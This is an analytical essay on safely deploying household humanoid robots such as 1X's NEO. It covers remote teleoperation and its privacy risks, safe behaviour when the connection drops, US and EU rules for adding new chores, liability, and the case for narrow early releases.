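*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, claims that a newer policy from Physical Intelligence can follow open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen, and combine skills to do new tasks. In one example, a robot loads a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person coaches it step by step. If customers can coach a robot in the same way, they can lead it into tasks that its maker never tested, some of them with hot appliances. A list of permitted tasks must then be actively enforced, because the robot is no longer limited to the tasks it was trained on.

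### Remote operators and no-go areas

When NEO can't do a task, its owner can schedule a session with a 1X employee who operates it remotely. The operator can connect only after the owner gives permission, by voice or on a phone. During the session, light rings on the sides of the robot's head change colour so people in the room can see that someone else is in control. Owners can also operate the robot themselves with a headset.

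Teleoperation lets the robot do more without relying on its learned policy, and 1X uses the sessions to train that policy. But it is an expensive way to do housework. If an operator costs $30 an hour, the $499 subscription pays for less than 17 hours a month, or about 33 minutes a day, with nothing left to cover the robot itself. Giving 10,000 homes half an hour a day would take 5,000 operator hours daily. With seven productive hours per shift and two days off a week, 1X would need about 1,000 operators, and more if most customers wanted help in the evening. The business works only if the robot soon needs much less help.

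The operator sees the home through wide-angle cameras at roughly the eye height of an adult. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms the robot may not enter. But as SMARTmania points out, blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table, and a robot that may not enter the bathroom can't clean it. A no-go area also restricts only where the robot walks, so its cameras could still see into a bedroom through an open door unless the software hides that part of the image.

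Owners can consent to all this, but their guests and children usually don't get the choice. Bernt Børnich, 1X's founder, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 expect to provide data from their homes. Sharing data is optional, and the company promises that the robot works without it.

Stored recordings remain a risk after the operator disconnects. In 2022, journalists reported that workers labelling training images from test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner had shared intimate pictures, which ended up on social media. A household should ask who can see stored recordings, and for how long, as well as who can connect live.

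### When the connection fails

A home connection can fail because someone restarts the router. The robot then has to reach a safe state by itself, possibly in the middle of a task it couldn't do without an operator. The rule Brettin and colleagues propose for vehicles applies here too, so operators should take the robot only into situations from which it can recover alone.

Stairs make it hard for a robot to stop safely. On a flat floor, it can put down a laundry basket and kneel, but halfway up a staircase it has nowhere to put the basket and no stable posture. Operators shouldn't take a NEO onto the stairs unless it can climb or descend them without help.

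1X says that NEO's onboard computer handles safety-critical functions without relying heavily on the cloud. That is necessary, but 1X would also have to show that the robot can put down whatever it's holding and sit when it loses its connection. The company could test this by cutting the connection at random moments during staff trials of every task on the list.

A widespread outage is less dangerous in homes than it was for Waymo in San Francisco, because robots that stop and kneel in separate homes don't block one another or an ambulance. A faulty update is more worrying than an outage, because it could make all the robots do the same dangerous thing at about the same time.

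### Who has to approve a new chore?

In the United States, no federal agency has to approve a household robot's safety before it goes on sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission acts mainly afterwards. Once a company learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, it must report it within 24 hours, and the commission can seek a recall. Federal safety law would let 1X lift its block on cooking at any time, whereas Waymo needs the DMV's permission to add a neighbourhood in California.

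ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, is voluntary. Its 2014 edition, which ISO is replacing, covers personal care robots, including "mobile servant robots", and, where appropriate, risks to pets and property. Makers who follow it assess the hazards of the robot's intended use and of foreseeable misuse. An assessment for folding laundry doesn't cover the hazards of frying food, so the maker should repeat the assessment whenever it adds a task.

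European law comes closer to requiring a new check. Since December 2024, the General Product Safety Regulation has listed a product's learning functions among the factors to consider in judging its safety. A new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, covers digital changes to a machine already in use. If the maker didn't plan a change and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, it can count as a substantial modification and require a new conformity assessment. The maker carries out this assessment itself for most machines, but an outside body must be involved for some machines whose safety functions use self-evolving machine learning.

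This is a weak check on new chores, because a maker that planned for cooking from the start could probably add it later without a new assessment. The regulation also leaves out many household appliances, so it may not cover a robot like NEO, which 1X plans to sell outside the United States from 2027.

Liability law applies after someone is hurt. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for defects introduced by its updates. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence but must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, although courts can ease that burden in technically complex cases. If a 1X employee operating the robot remotely knocks someone over, the company will probably be responsible for its employee's mistake, but it may not be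 if the owner was operating the robot with the headset.

The prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful, but a family may still not know that an overnight update allows their robot to use the oven. Owners should at least have to switch on each new unsupervised task themselves, after reading what it involves. Waymo did something similar with freeway rides, which it first offered only to passengers who had opted in to new features.

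### Varied homes early, or narrow tasks first?

Supporters of early deployment argue that robots can learn to handle real homes only by working in many of them. Børnich says that "more robots mean the fastest path to physical AI". The π0.5 experiments support part of this argument, that variety helps, since performance improved with data from more locations even when the total amount of data stayed the same.

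They give much weaker support for selling robots early. Black and colleagues trained a model on data that staff collected in about 100 homes, and it performed nearly as well as a version trained on the test rooms. Figure got varied data without putting robots in people's homes. Participants film their own chores with phones and wearable cameras, and Figure says the collection grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, it would add 400 hours, as much as Black and colleagues recorded with their wheeled robots, in less than 12 minutes. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that Figure has committed a billion dollars over a year to paying for such videos. Figure had earlier announced a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes, according to Figure's *Project Go-Big*.

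An hour of human video is less useful than an hour of robot data, because a camera doesn't record how hard a hand grips and a robot's body moves differently from a person's. Real use also reveals things that neither source contains, such as what people ask for after the first month and how the robot fails. Even a robot's errors can be useful data. π0.7's developers, for example, trained it partly on failed runs labelled as mistakes.

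Real use also reveals rare hazards. Suppose a robot does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours. At 15 minutes each, Figure's 420 attempts would total about 105 hours, which gives roughly a 1% chance of seeing it happen. In 10,000 homes, with each robot working an hour a day, it would happen about once a day. If a fix took a month, about 30 households would be exposed to the danger before it arrived. In 100 homes, the first case would take about 100 days to appear, but far fewer people would be at risk. This favours a small first release, with operators watching, over 10,000 robots in the first year.

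Robot vacuum cleaners are the best precedent for starting with a narrow task. The first Roomba went on sale in 2002, and companies have since sold tens of millions of robot vacuums without mapping or approving each home in advance. The robots work around children, pets and clutter, and they often fail by getting stuck on cables or spreading dog feces across the carpet. Injuries seem to be rare, but in 2015 a robot vacuum in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and firefighters had to free her.

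Robot vacuum cleaners can go almost anywhere in a home because their narrow task can be done by a small, weak machine. One that weighs 4 kilograms and moves at 0.3 metres per second has about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy. A NEO humanoid that topples from standing releases about 250 joules. The vacuum cleaner doesn't have to recognise a child to avoid seriously hurting one, and it can't reach the hob or pick up a knife.

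Critics of the narrow approach can point out that two decades of robot vacuuming didn't produce a robot that folds towels. A robot that only cleans floors collects data only about floors. But makers have started to add tasks in small steps. In 2025, Roborock began selling a robot vacuum with a folding arm that can lift up to 300 grams, enough for a sock but not for a full kettle. This weight limit applies in every home, even when the arm's software misidentifies an object.

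NEO combines both approaches: it works in varied homes but may do only a few tasks alone. Its soft body, low weight for its height, and the block on cooking make it safer. But it lacks the vacuum cleaner's main protection, because a machine tall and strong enough to do most household chores can also fall on someone or drop something heavy. 1X should therefore release each task only after tests in many staffed homes, and should keep NEO away from small children until the company has evidence from homes where children live.
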